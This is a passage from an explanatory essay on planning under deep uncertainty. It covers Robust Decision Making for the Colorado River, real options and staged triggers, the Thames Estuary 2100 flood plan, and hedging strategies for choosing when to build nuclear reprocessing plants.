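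Suppose the first batch contains three plans. Plan P costs $2 billion and leads to ten years of shortage, plan Q costs $4 billion and leads to four, and plan R costs $5 billion and leads to six. Q is cheaper and more reliable than R, so the algorithm discards R. It keeps P and Q because neither is better on both measures. It then mixes their settings, makes some random changes and tests the new batch. After many rounds, it has a set of plans in which improving one measure means worsening another. Analysts test this set in a wide range of futures, and decision-makers can see how much of one goal they would have to give up for another before they say how much they value each.

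The usual version has a weakness at the first stage, because analysts often run the search under best-estimate conditions and test for robustness only afterwards. Plan R might have coped with a severe drought much better than P or Q, but the search has already discarded it. Searching in many futures from the start would avoid this, but testing 5,000 candidate plans in 1,000 futures would need five million simulations. In North Carolina, Raleigh and three neighbouring cities used the method to coordinate their water plans, replacing fixed operating rules with triggers that respond to the current risk of running short of water.

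### What planners did with the Colorado results

The 2012 Colorado River Basin study's median projection was a 9% fall in flow and an annual shortfall of 3.2 million acre-feet by 2060, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reported that several options worked consistently well in the study, including urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination. The basin's governments then developed the options with the least regret.

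Reclamation then used similar methods for a harder decision, the rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead after the existing ones expire at the end of 2026. Its draft analysis of January 2026 compared alternatives in two ways (Bureau of Reclamation, *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty*, 2026). Robustness analysis measured how well each alternative met its goals over a broad range of flows, and vulnerability analysis identified the flows in which it was likely to fail. For the final version, analysts simulated every alternative with 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model. In a comment published by Audubon (2026), conservation groups welcomed the approach because it did not assume that the river would soon recover.

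The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) warned that in critically dry futures, even cuts of unprecedented size might not stabilise the reservoirs. Yet the seven states missed a federal deadline in February to agree on new rules. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reported that by the summer the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1957.

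In August the federal government imposed its own plan, which sets outer limits until 2036 and lets officials issue new operating rules within them every two years. The Lower Basin could face mandatory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, while the Upper Basin has only a voluntary conservation target of up to 200,000 acre-feet. For 2027 and 2028, the Lower Basin must cut its use by 1.25 million acre-feet, with Arizona taking the largest share. Nevada sued on 24 August. Among other complaints, it alleged that the government had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026).

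Advocates of RDM hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. The 2012 Colorado River study helped the states agree on where the system was vulnerable, but that agreement did not settle their later dispute over which of them should give up water. The failed negotiations are evidence against the stronger claims for RDM as a way to reach consensus, but it would be unfair to judge the method by them alone. The states might have done no better with a conventional forecast, and the analysis may have helped the government prepare its own plan.

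### How far can users trust the results?

The ranges that analysts choose for the inputs can change how often a plan fails in the study. The invented water plan failed in 20% of its futures. With the same river and the same plan, it would have failed in 40% if the analysts had left out the five wettest flow levels, and in only 10% if they had added ten even wetter ones. The success rates in an RDM study are therefore not probabilities, although readers can easily mistake them for probabilities.

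Practitioners reply that users should focus on the conditions in which a plan fails, rather than on the failure rates. This is good advice because low flow with high demand is the dangerous combination in all three versions of the example. But it works only if the range tested includes those conditions. Without the three driest flow levels, the analysts would have seen two failures instead of 20 and might have approved the plan. People who would once have argued about the forecast may therefore argue about the ranges instead. The Colorado analysis drew this kind of objection when some experts complained that the flow estimates in the January draft did not allow for future scarcity, as Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* reported.

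Info-gap results depend on the central estimate, which is why info-gap picked plan A (which works from 80 to 120) over plan B (90 to 900) in the earlier example. RDM results depend on the outer limits of the range sampled. An analyst who sampled values from 0 to 1,000 would prefer B, but one who sampled only from 80 to 120 would find that A succeeded in every case and B in three-quarters of them. RDM is safer when the estimate is little better than a guess, provided the analysts set wide limits.

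Sampling cannot reveal a danger that the model leaves out. In the Colorado model, the simulated manager starts the next project as soon as the reservoirs fall below the trigger. Decisions about the real river involve seven states, a federal department and the courts, and the states could not agree on new rules even with the reservoirs at record lows. Robalino and Lempert likewise did not examine whether a later legislature would keep the tax and subsidy rules an earlier one had passed. Both studies therefore probably overstate how well their adaptive strategies would work in practice. Analysts could add delays and broken promises to the list of uncertainties, and later work at RAND has used RDM to study whether governments would keep a climate policy in place.

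Cost is another obstacle. A study needs a model that runs quickly and includes the levers under discussion. Reclamation already had a model of the river, but building one is often too expensive for a small agency. Researchers are trying to develop cheaper studies in which experts and stakeholders build a simple model together, which is easier to question but leaves more out. They are also trying to work out how few futures a study can use without changing its ranking of strategies.

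There is little evidence on whether people make better decisions with RDM. Ten large American water utilities, through an alliance on climate planning, recommend methods of this kind as best practice, which shows that professionals find the methods useful but not that their plans have improved. Researchers have run a few laboratory experiments and at least one field trial, and practitioners say the method needs much more evaluation. Researchers could give several groups of planners the same problem, have some use RDM and others use a good conventional forecast, and then test their plans in futures none of them had seen. This would avoid waiting decades for real-world results.

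## How can a plan be built so that it can change course?

Under the adaptive strategies for the Colorado River, new projects started only when the reservoirs fell below set levels. Analysts designing such a plan must work out how much to commit at the start and what evidence should prompt the next step. Economists approached this problem by asking how much waiting is worth.

### The value of waiting

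In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be warier of steps they cannot reverse. Arrow and Fisher considered developing a natural area that could never return to its wild state. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will tend to develop too much too early, because the calculation leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook on real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to start, expand, delay or abandon a project later.

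Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either 100 or −80, with equal probability. Building now is worth 10 on average. The owner could instead wait until the outcome is known, which costs 15 if the project then goes ahead. After bad news the owner would drop the project and lose nothing, so waiting is worth half of 85, or 42.5, on average.

| Course | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
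| Build now, with no way back | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Build now, and recover r if it fails | 100 | −80 + r | 10 + r/2 |
| Wait, then decide | 85 | 0 | 42.5 |

If the owner can undo a failed project and recover r, building now is better when r exceeds 65. When r is 65, the owner loses 15 from a failure, the same as from delaying a success. Minimax regret gives the same threshold without using the odds, since the largest regret is 15 for waiting and 80 − r for building now.

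The example shows that option value, often cited as a reason for delay, can also favour early action. An owner who can easily undo a mistake loses little by starting, and gains the benefits sooner. Even an irreversible project is worth starting at once if the chance of failure is below about 16%. Waiting has no value if the owner learns nothing from it. An owner who still faced even odds after the delay would expect to lose 5 by building, so would never build.

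Regulators often face irreversible losses whether they act early or wait. A factory cannot recover the money it spends on pollution controls, which is a reason to delay requiring them, but the pollution may also be impossible to remove, which is a reason to require them early. Pindyck has studied environmental policy with both kinds of loss. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of each loss and on how soon better evidence will arrive.

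### Choosing the first step with the second in mind

The comparison between building and waiting is a small case of a two-stage recourse problem. Let x be the first step and y the recourse decision, the later choice that people make once they know the state of the world s. If v(x, y, s) is the total payoff, the rule is to choose the x with the largest value of

Σ p(s) max over y of v(x, y, s).

The planner assumes the best second step will follow each outcome, averages the results, and picks the first step with the best average. The maximum is inside the sum because the planner chooses y after learning s. If the planner had to fix y at the start, the maximum would move outside the sum, and waiting in the example would be worth 0 instead of 42.5, a difference equal to the value of being able to respond.

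When the odds are in dispute, planners can keep the second step and replace the average with the worst regret. They then choose the x with the smallest value of

max over s of [m(s) − max over y of v(x, y, s)],

where m(s) is the best payoff in state s, as before. Decision trees for the nuclear fuel cycle have this two-stage structure.

Analysts solve problems with more stages by backward induction, which starts with the last decision. They find the best action for every situation that could exist at that point and record its value. They then move back one stage, treat those values as the payoffs, and repeat until they reach the first decision. In the example, the last decision is whether to build after the news arrives. The best action is to build after good news, for 85, and not to build after bad news, for 0. These values average 42.5, which the owner compares with the 10 from building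 at once.

A decision tree soon becomes unwieldy as stages are added. With two actions and two possible findings at each stage, one stage has four branches, five stages have 1,024, and ten have more than a million. Financial analysts shrink such trees by treating a rise followed by a fall as equivalent to a fall followed by a rise, so ten movements of a share price lead to 11 end points instead of 1,024.

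Cardin, Zhang and Nuttall (2017), in *Strategic Real Option and Flexibility Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain why this shortcut fails for physical systems. If electricity demand rises and then falls, a country may have built a power station that it would not have built if demand had fallen first. They also wanted to include public acceptance of nuclear power, but each extra uncertainty makes the tree harder to solve.

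Their alternative was to simulate many possible futures and search for a good decision rule that uses only what the operator would know at the time. For example, the operator of a plant that burns waste might expand it after the city's waste has exceeded its capacity for several years running. The analyst then has to choose only a few numbers, such as how many years to wait, instead of an action for every branch. In their model, flexible plans for nuclear capacity did better than the best rigid one. Building in phases and leaving room to expand a site helped most, while extending the life of old plants added less. A plan with more choices should do at least as well in a model if the choices are cheap to keep and the operator follows the rule, so the ranking of the options is more informative than the fact that flexible plans did better.

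### Signposts, triggers and prepared responses

A decision rule of this kind still needs somebody to collect the figures and somebody with the authority to act on them. In 2001, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave set out a procedure for governments that they called adaptive policymaking. Officials first agree on a goal and a basic plan. They then list the ways the plan could fail (its vulnerabilities) and deal with some of them immediately. For the rest, they choose signposts (indicators to watch) and triggers (the values at which they will act), and prepare the responses in advance.

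The table applies the procedure to an invented case, a city that lets a company hire out electric scooters.

| Part of the plan | Scooter scheme |
|---|---|
| Basic plan | License 2,000 scooters for three years |
| Protection against a nearly certain problem | Mark out parking bays from the first day, because riders will otherwise block pavements |
| Protection against a possible problem | Cap the speed, in case injuries are common |
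| Signpost | Hospital admissions per 100,000 rides |
| Trigger | More than three for two quarters running |
| Defensive response, which keeps the basic plan | Lower the speed cap and stop hire at night |
| Corrective response, which changes the basic plan | Halve the number of scooters |
| Response to unexpectedly good news | License more scooters if injuries are rare and car journeys fall |
| Reassessment | Start again if the scheme's basic assumptions no longer hold |

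Planners can easily neglect to specify how a rule will loosen if the news is good. People will resist the first stage if they expect later stages only to tighten the rule. Adaptive plans also have a weakness, because officials can set signposts (indicators that a plan may need to change) only for failures they have thought of. Robust Decision Making is one way to find more possible failures.

### Mapping the routes

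Adaptive policymaking protects a single basic plan. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, including Walker, extended it to sequences of plans in a method called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Analysts first find each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting the goal. They then work out which measures could replace it and draw the possible sequences as a map like that of an underground railway. Stations show where planners can switch measures, and terminals show where a measure no longer meets the goal.

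The tipping point is a physical condition, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about when it will arrive. Suppose a coastal city has three possible measures.

| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | Years from now, at 0.5 cm a year | Years from now, at 1.5 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher walls | 60 cm | 120 | 40 |
| Higher walls and land that can store floodwater | 90 cm | 180 | 60 |
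| New barrier | 180 cm | 360 | 120 |

The city can raise its walls now under either forecast. Later it can either build a new barrier right away or use the storage land first, which would gain it 20 years if the sea rises quickly and 60 if it rises slowly. But if developers build houses on the land in the meantime, the city can no longer use it for storage. The map therefore shows inexpensive actions to take now, such as protecting the land, that matter only for later choices.

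The city cannot wait until the sea has risen by 60 cm before it orders the barrier. The latest safe trigger is

T = K − g(L + d) − e,

where K is the tipping point, g is the fastest plausible rise per year, L is the lead time, d is the time people need to notice the change and decide, and e is an allowance for measurement error. If the barrier takes 20 years to build, the decision takes five and the error could be 3 cm, the trigger is 60 − 1.5 × 25 − 3, or 19.5 cm. A rule for AI that tightens at a set level of capability needs the same calculation. If T is already below today's level, the city has run out of time to wait and must start at once or find a stopgap.

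A trigger that is safe when the sea rises fast can be wasteful when it rises slowly. At 0.5 cm a year, a city that acted at 19.5 cm would finish its barrier 56 years before needing it. The city can reduce this waste by monitoring the rate of rise as well as the level and recalculating the trigger at each review, provided the rate cannot increase between reviews by more than the formula allows.

### The Thames Estuary plan

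The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a high or storm tide threatens the city. Its builders expected it to last until 2030, but the Environment Agency later concluded it could serve until 2070. When the agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012, Met Office modelling suggested the local sea level could rise by 20 to 90 cm this century, according to Carbon Brief. Planners chose a pathways approach because of this uncertainty and because the works would be long-lived and hard to reverse, as changingclimate.ca's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains.

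The plan for the Thames Estuary fixes the heights that the defences must reach at each stage but allows the dates to change. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), every five years officials check ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and the number of barrier closures, and every ten years they revise the whole plan. They bring the deadlines forward if the sea rises faster than expected and can postpone them if it rises more slowly. The current dates come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

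| Deadline | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some defences downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm | They will no longer give the required protection against storm tides |
| 2040 | Choose what will replace or improve the barrier | Design and construction take many years |
| 2050 | Raise some defences upstream by about 50 cm | They must hold back higher everyday tides |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working, and raise downstream defences by another 100–150 cm | The present barrier will no longer give the required protection |
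| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm | Everyday tides will be higher again |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates | Still higher walls would change the riverside too much |

The agency wants to keep barrier closures to an average of 50 a year, because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. Raising the walls upstream helps the agency stay within this threshold, because it can then let more tides through.

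The agency is keeping seven options for the barrier open until 2040, from improving the existing gates to building new ones further downstream. Four of them have very similar balances of costs and benefits on present estimates. Their similarity justifies waiting only if evidence that arrives before 2040 could show which is best. Keeping the options open also means that the agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, in an area where demand for land is very high. It has marked areas of interest of 4 and 7 square kilometres at the two possible sites for a new barrier.

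The first full review showed that the plan could change. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that sea levels had risen at about the expected rate, which gave no reason to move the 2070 date. But the barrier was closing more often, and the agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates future closures using tides, storm surges, river flow and forecasting errors, and report that its results contributed to a change of deadline.

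Other changes came from better estimates of lead time. The original planners had been about right on sea level but had underestimated how long institutions take to act. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency moved the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream works from five years to between 10 and 15.

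Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior agency officials thought London would need a replacement between 2050 and 2060, because extreme weather had forced the agency to use the gates more often and they were wearing out faster. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reports their estimate that a new barrier could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If both estimates are right, the government needed to decide between 2020 and 2030, not in 2040. The newspaper did not name the officials, and the agency's guidance of December 2025 still gave 2070. The agency's director for flood risk told the newspaper only that it was "actively assessing options", including replacement.

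The Thames plan is good evidence that a government can run a staged plan for more than a decade and revise it when the facts change. Its most expensive decision is still to come, so it isn't yet evidence that such a plan delivers a large, irreversible step on time.

### What makes a trigger usable

The signal has to be accurate enough to act on. Suppose the owner in the first example waits for a test result that is right only 80% of the time, whether the news is good or bad. One in five of the projects that go ahead will fail, and waiting is worth 24.5 instead of 42.5. If the test is right less than about 64% of the time, building at once is better.

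The barrier's closures show how noise can mislead. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the gates closed 50 times in 2013–14. A trigger set at 50 closures in any one year would have fired, and the rising sea would have seemed to be the cause. But Carbon Brief reports that 38 of the first 43 closures that season were to relieve river flooding and only five were to keep out the tide. The agency's limit is an average, which avoids this mistake but takes years to reveal a real change. The same trade-off affects any rule that requires several bad readings in a row. If a harmless year has a 10% chance of a bad reading, and the years are independent, two in a row have only a 1% chance, but every extra year of confirmation adds to d in the formula. Even long records of river flow may not be enough to distinguish a lasting change from chance. The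 2021 review found an increase but could not tell which it was.

A signpost must also give enough warning. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the barrier's builders expected two or three closures a year, but the average since the mid-2000s has been six or seven. The officials quoted in 2026 expected 50 a year by 2035. Such a steep increase is plausible because each rise in sea level brings more ordinary high tides up to the closing level. A planner who extended the past trend in closures linearly would therefore act too late. Sea level gives earlier warning. If the 2035 forecast is right, closures will reach the limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

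Whoever sets a trigger should check who can influence the indicator it relies on. The Environment Agency plans to change how it operates the Thames Barrier in 2035, because it cannot keep closing the gates for river floods and still rely on them until 2070. This is a sensible way to preserve the barrier, though it will increase the flood risk in parts of west London. It will also reduce the number of closures, an indicator the agency controls, without changing the sea level. A regulated company with the same control over an indicator could use it to avoid a stricter stage. A trigger is therefore safer if it uses measurements that the company does not produce, or that somebody else can check.

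The hardest condition to meet is that the later step actually happens. The recourse formula assumes that a future government will take the best second step, but that government may have other priorities or no money. The Environment Agency promised to publish a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap between government funds and the plan's costs, including a way to pay for a new barrier. According to Rosanes, the £20 billion still had no agreed source in 2026. Rosanes also reports doubts within the agency about raising the upstream walls, because so many landowners would have to cooperate. Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, criticised the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and noted that London got its barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood.

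Planners can include this risk in the calculation. In the earlier invented example, the partial step cost 25 if the technology was harmful, assuming the rules tightened in time. Suppose the loss is the full 100 if the second stage is blocked. With a 10% chance of harm, the partial step still costs less on average than strict rules if the tightening is at least 36% likely. With a 20% chance of harm, the tightening must be at least 83% likely. A government that doubts its successors will act therefore has reason to do more at the start.

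A government can prepare the legal powers for a later step in advance, set aside the money for it, and name the official who must take it. Legislators can go further and make the response automatic unless they vote to stop it. This protects the plan against delay, but a false alarm would also trigger the response, so automatic triggers suit responses that are easy to reverse. For an expensive and permanent step, such as a new barrier, one government can probably bind the next only to a firm date for a decision.

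## What does hedging look like in nuclear fuel cycle planning?

Fuel leaves a nuclear reactor after a few years with most of its uranium unused. In the light water reactors that generate American nuclear power, spent fuel is about 93% uranium, 5% fission products (the highly radioactive remains of split atoms) and just over 1% plutonium and other heavy elements. A country can bury this fuel deep underground. It can also reprocess the fuel by separating the ingredients chemically, then bury the fission products and burn the plutonium and other heavy elements in fast reactors, which can run on them.

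Reprocessing leaves less waste to bury, but it requires expensive plants and a new kind of reactor. Whether it is worth the money depends partly on the price of burial, which nobody will know for certain until a repository opens. A country that waits until then may have too little time to build the plants, much as London may run out of time to replace its barrier. Phathanapirom used this choice to test hedging strategies in the 2014 thesis that also supplied the grape growers' example. Hedging strategies are near-term courses that limit losses and keep later choices available while the planner waits for better information. Phathanapirom and Schneider (2016) published the method and the case study in a journal.

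### A repository with an unknown price

The model starts in 2015 with 100 gigawatts of light water reactors. Demand for nuclear power grows by 2% a year, so the fleet is more than five times as large by 2100. The planner doesn't learn which of five disposal costs applies until a repository opens in 2070.

| Disposal cost | Odds | Burying spent fuel, per kg | Burying high-level waste, per kg | Disposal cost saved by reprocessing 1 kg of spent fuel |
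|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/9 | $400 | $3,200 | $230 |
| Medium-low | 2/9 | $650 | $5,200 | $380 |
| Medium | 1/3 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $580 |
| Medium-high | 2/9 | $1,950 | $15,600 | $1,130 |
| High | 1/9 | $6,500 | $52,000 | $3,760 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the fission products, 5.3% of the spent fuel, as the only high-level waste. At the medium cost, burying a kilogram of spent fuel costs $1,000. Reprocessing it would leave 53 grams of fission products, which cost about $420 to bury, a saving of $580. The saving covers Phathanapirom's standard reprocessing price of $1,850 a kilogram only in the high-cost state. The calculation leaves out the uranium saved and the extra cost of fast reactors, but it matches the pattern of the full results.

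The three lower costs come from engineering estimates. Phathanapirom set the two higher costs at three and ten times the central estimate of $650, to represent unforeseen problems in building or running the repository.

In 2050 the planner receives an early cost estimate, perhaps from engineering studies or construction data. The estimate is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and each leaves three neighbouring costs possible, all equally likely. A low or medium estimate rules out the high-cost state, while a high estimate raises its probability from 1/9 to 1/3.

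The planner can build one reprocessing plant, or none, in 2030 and every ten years through 2090. Each plant handles 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, roughly half of what the starting fleet discharges. These seven yes-or-no choices make 2⁷ = 128 building plans, and running each at five disposal costs takes 640 simulations. The simulator, VEGAS, adds as many fast reactors as the recovered fuel can supply, up to half of all new capacity.

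The planner has to decide on the plants for 2030, 2040 and 2050 without the cost estimate, because work on even the 2050 plant must begin before the estimate is ready. The estimate can guide the choices for 2060 and 2070. By the time the planner knows the true cost, only the 2080 and 2090 plants are left to decide, so a planner who has waited until then can build at most two plants.

Building too many plants is also expensive. The model calculates the price of reprocessing a kilogram as

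u = F/M + w,

where F is the plants' fixed cost per year, M is the amount they process and w is the running cost per kilogram. If the plants run at half capacity, each kilogram has to cover twice as much of the fixed cost.

Phathanapirom judged the plans by three measures. Let c(k) be the cost of a unit of electricity in year k, E(k) the amount generated that year, and N = 86 the number of years.

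| Measure | The planner makes this as small as possible |
|---|---|
| Average cost | (1/N) Σ c(k) |
| Total cost | Σ c(k) E(k) |
| Maximum cost | the largest c(k) in any year |

The average weights every year equally, whereas total cost gives later years more weight because the fleet generates more than five times as much electricity in 2100 as in 2015.

### The best plan for each cost

If the planner knew the disposal cost from the start, the best plan would be to build four reprocessing plants in the high-cost state and none in the other four states. These numbers are the same under all three measures, but the dates differ. Even at the highest disposal cost, a sixth or seventh plant would be partly idle.

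Planners usually treat uncertainty about the fuel cycle by describing several scenarios and finding the best plan for each. Phathanapirom, Haas and Leibowicz's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Fuel Cycle Transition Analysis Under Uncertainty* points out that this method assumes the decision-maker knows which scenario will occur. With five scenarios, it produces five plans, but the planner in 2030 has to follow one.

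Combining the five plans into one does not solve the problem. A majority vote would select no plants, whether the loss in the high-cost state was small or ruinous. Averaging the number of plants in each plan, weighted by the plan's odds, gives four-ninths of a plant. Rounding this up to one would give the planner no reason to think that one plant does tolerably well in all five states, and no instructions for when the news arrives.

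A good hedge can include a step that is not in the best plan for any scenario. Higle and Wallace's *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* illustrates this with a furniture company that makes desks, tables and chairs. A chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10, so the best plan contains no chairs whether demand is low, medium or high. But if the company has to buy its wood and labour before it knows the demand, and can decide afterwards what to make, the best plan is to buy enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand turns out to be low, the company then makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs.

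The chairs are worth making in that case because the company has already paid for the materials, so each chair brings in $10 that it would otherwise lose. With the chairs as a fallback, the company can buy more materials at the start. Its expected profit is $1,730, compared with $1,142 if it must also fix production in advance. If it bought and made the average of the three scenario plans, its expected profit would be $865, and it would lose $6,035 when demand was low. Someone who plans for one known scenario never needs a fallback, so studying the scenarios separately cannot show what a fallback is worth.

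Likewise, building one or two reprocessing plants early and then stopping is not the best plan at any of the five disposal costs, since the best number is always zero or four. But building one or two can still be a reasonable way to begin when the disposal cost is unknown.

Hedging and scenario planning can use the same 640 simulations, which cover 128 plans at each of five disposal costs. A scenario planner looks for the best plan at each cost, while a planner looking for a hedge checks how each plan does at all five. The second planner still needs the best result at each cost to measure the regret of the other plans.

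Studies of climate policy had already used hedging in this way. Loulou and Kanudia (2009) thought its main advantage over scenario analysis was that it gives a single strategy to follow while the uncertainty lasts. *Robust Responses to Climate Change via Stochastic MARKAL* (1996) modeled Québec's energy system and found that a hedging strategy cost significantly less than any of the plans that assumed perfect foresight.

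### When the hedges build

Phathanapirom chose the hedges using two rules. Minimax regret minimizes the largest possible regret, while expected regret minimizes the average regret, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The thesis repeats the analysis with cheaper disposal of high-level waste and with cheaper fast reactors.

| Case | Measure | Minimax regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
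| Main case | Average cost | Starts building by 2050 | Waits for the 2070 news |
| Main case | Total cost | Starts in 2060 or 2070 | Waits for the 2070 news |
| Main case | Maximum cost | Waits for the 2070 news | Waits for the 2070 news |
| Cheaper waste disposal | Average cost | One plant by 2050 | None by 2050 |
| Cheaper waste disposal | Total cost | One plant by 2050 | None by 2050 |
| Cheaper waste disposal | Maximum cost | Two plants by 2050 | None before 2080 |
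| Cheaper fast reactors | Average cost | Six plants | Far fewer |
| Cheaper fast reactors | Total cost | Six plants | Six plants |
| Cheaper fast reactors | Maximum cost | Waits, and builds only if disposal cost is high | Waits, and builds only if disposal cost is high |

In the main case, a planner who applies minimax regret to average cost builds early, then abandons the transition unless disposal turns out to be in the high-cost state. That state has a one-in-nine probability, so the early building will usually prove unnecessary. The planner accepts a moderate loss in the likelier states to avoid a large one if the country has to bury all its fuel at $6,500 a kilogram. A planner who applies minimax regret to total cost instead waits for the 2050 estimate, and has a reason to build in 2060 or 2070 only if that estimate is high.

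A planner who minimizes expected regret waits, because building nothing is the best plan in states with a combined probability of eight in nine. Waiting has lower average regret than the minimax regret plan, but the loss is usually larger when it goes wrong. The planner then has only two building dates left and has to catch up.

In the case with cheaper waste disposal, burying high-level waste costs three times as much as burying spent fuel, instead of eight times. By the rough calculation above, reprocessing a kilogram of fuel in the medium-high state now saves about $1,640 in disposal, close to its $1,850 price. The choice is close enough that the perfect-information plan for that state depends on which cost is minimized. Minimizing average or maximum cost leads to two plants, while minimizing total cost leads to none. All three minimax hedges now build at least one plant by 2050, but hedging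 on expected regret still means waiting.

The assumed ratio of three is favourable to reprocessing, since the engineering estimates that Phathanapirom used imply ratios of about four, eight and ten. Phathanapirom chose three as an illustration.

The change in reactor costs has a larger effect. Reactor construction accounts for nearly 80% of the cost of electricity when the country buries its fuel at the medium-low price, so a modest change in construction cost can outweigh a large change in the price of burial. Phathanapirom cut the construction cost of fast reactors from $4,200 to $3,000 per kilowatt and left light water reactors at $3,500. With perfect information, the planner should still build no plants at the three lower disposal costs. At the two higher ones, the planner should build six, whether judging by average or total cost. The loss from starting late is now so large that a planner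 using total cost builds six plants under either rule.

Phathanapirom concludes that if fast reactors are cheap enough, a country should move to reprocessing quickly regardless of the cost of disposal. That is reasonable advice for a planner who does not yet know the disposal cost, but a planner who knew it would be low should still build nothing. The assumption about reactors is also optimistic. The source of the estimates gives low, central and high construction costs, and fast reactors are more expensive than light water reactors at each level. They are cheaper here only because Phathanapirom pairs the low estimate for fast reactors with the central one for light water reactors.

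### Is a partial transition generally best?

According to the thesis abstract, the best hedge is generally a partial move to reprocessing before the repository opens. The results only partly support this. In the main case, only two of the six combinations of decision rule and measure lead to any construction before 2070. With cheaper waste disposal, all three minimax hedges start by 2050, but none of the expected-regret hedges do. With cheaper fast reactors, three of the six combinations call for six of a possible seven plants, which is close to a full move.

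Phathanapirom also concludes that the planner should consistently wait as long as possible before building when fast reactors cost more than $3,000 per kilowatt. But in the main case, which assumes $4,200, the planner builds early under minimax regret with average cost.

Both statements are too broad. Whether the hedge starts early depends on which loss the planner most wants to avoid and how they measure it, and reactor calculations cannot settle either choice. In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Phathanapirom and Schneider claim more modestly that the hedging strategies preserve significant flexibility to change course. The thesis better supports that claim, although a planner who waits until 2070 keeps the money but can no longer use five of the seven building dates.

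### How one measure distorted the results

Minimising the maximum cost of electricity makes the choice of plan depend on a single year out of 86. In the high-cost state, the plan with the lowest average cost has enough capacity to reprocess almost all the fuel, but the country has to bury, at $6,500 a kilogram, most of the fuel discharged in 2099 and 2100. The cost of electricity jumps in those two years, so a planner minimising the maximum cost would reject the plan, although it is cheaper in most other years.

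Part of this jump comes from ending the simulation in 2160. It runs that long to account for later costs, but plants that operated beyond that date could eventually reprocess the fuel discharged in 2100. The measure is also sensitive to brief price rises when plants stand idle.

The maximum-cost measure can also prevent a worthwhile investment. The model assigns the cost of reprocessing to the year in which the fuel left the reactor. With cheaper fast reactors, this cost therefore falls in early years, before the country has built any of the reactors that will save it money. At the medium-high disposal cost, a planner using average or total cost would build six plants, while one using maximum cost would build none. In the case with cheaper waste disposal, a planner in the high-cost state who uses maximum cost waits until 2090 instead of building in both 2080 and 2090, which increases regret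 by about 30%.

Phathanapirom recommends against using the measure here, but says a very cautious planner may sometimes want it. Even that planner would do better to average costs over periods of five or ten years. A cap on average costs in the worst decade would protect consumers from lasting high prices without basing the plan on one unusual year.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The hedge in the main case exists only because of the high-cost $6,500 state. If Phathanapirom had left it out, building nothing would have been the best plan in all four remaining states, and both rules would have chosen it. Under minimax regret, the extreme states alone can determine the choice. *Minimax Regret Strategies for Greenhouse Gas Abatement*, a study of Québec, found this with five possible emissions targets.

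Phathanapirom presents this as a convenience, since the modeller need only identify a worst case, not describe every future realistically. But the case for building early then depends on the worst-case disposal cost, which in this study is ten times an engineering estimate. A planner should find the disposal cost at which the hedge first appears, then ask whether a cost that high is credible. In the rough calculation above, reprocessing begins to pay when disposal costs about $3,200 a kilogram. This figure ignores reactor costs, but engineers could discuss it more usefully than the odds of an unspecified disaster.

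In the model, the cost always becomes known in 2070, but Phathanapirom and Schneider (2015), in *Hedging against uncertainty in the nuclear fuel cycle*, used 2060 for a similar case. Learning the cost in 2060 would leave three later building dates instead of two. If the repository opened 20 years late, in 2090, no building dates would remain. The model should therefore treat the opening date as uncertain, especially since delay and high cost might well have the same causes.

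The planner's actions in the model don't change what there is to learn or when. Phathanapirom (2018) observed in *Autonomous Dynamic Decision Making in Fuel Cycle Simulators* that, in practice, people often act partly to resolve an uncertainty. A government could pay for more thorough studies of the repository site, or build a small reprocessing plant to find out what a large one would cost. The 128 plans contain only full-size plants, so the study may overstate the cost of a useful hedge.

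The planner is unsure only about the disposal cost and knows exactly what reactors will cost and how fast demand will grow. The additional cases change one input each and then treat the new value as known. They show that the hedge is sensitive to these inputs, but not what a planner should do when unsure about several at once. Cheaper fast reactors changed the results so much that their cost probably should have been the main uncertainty, or at least a second one alongside the disposal cost.

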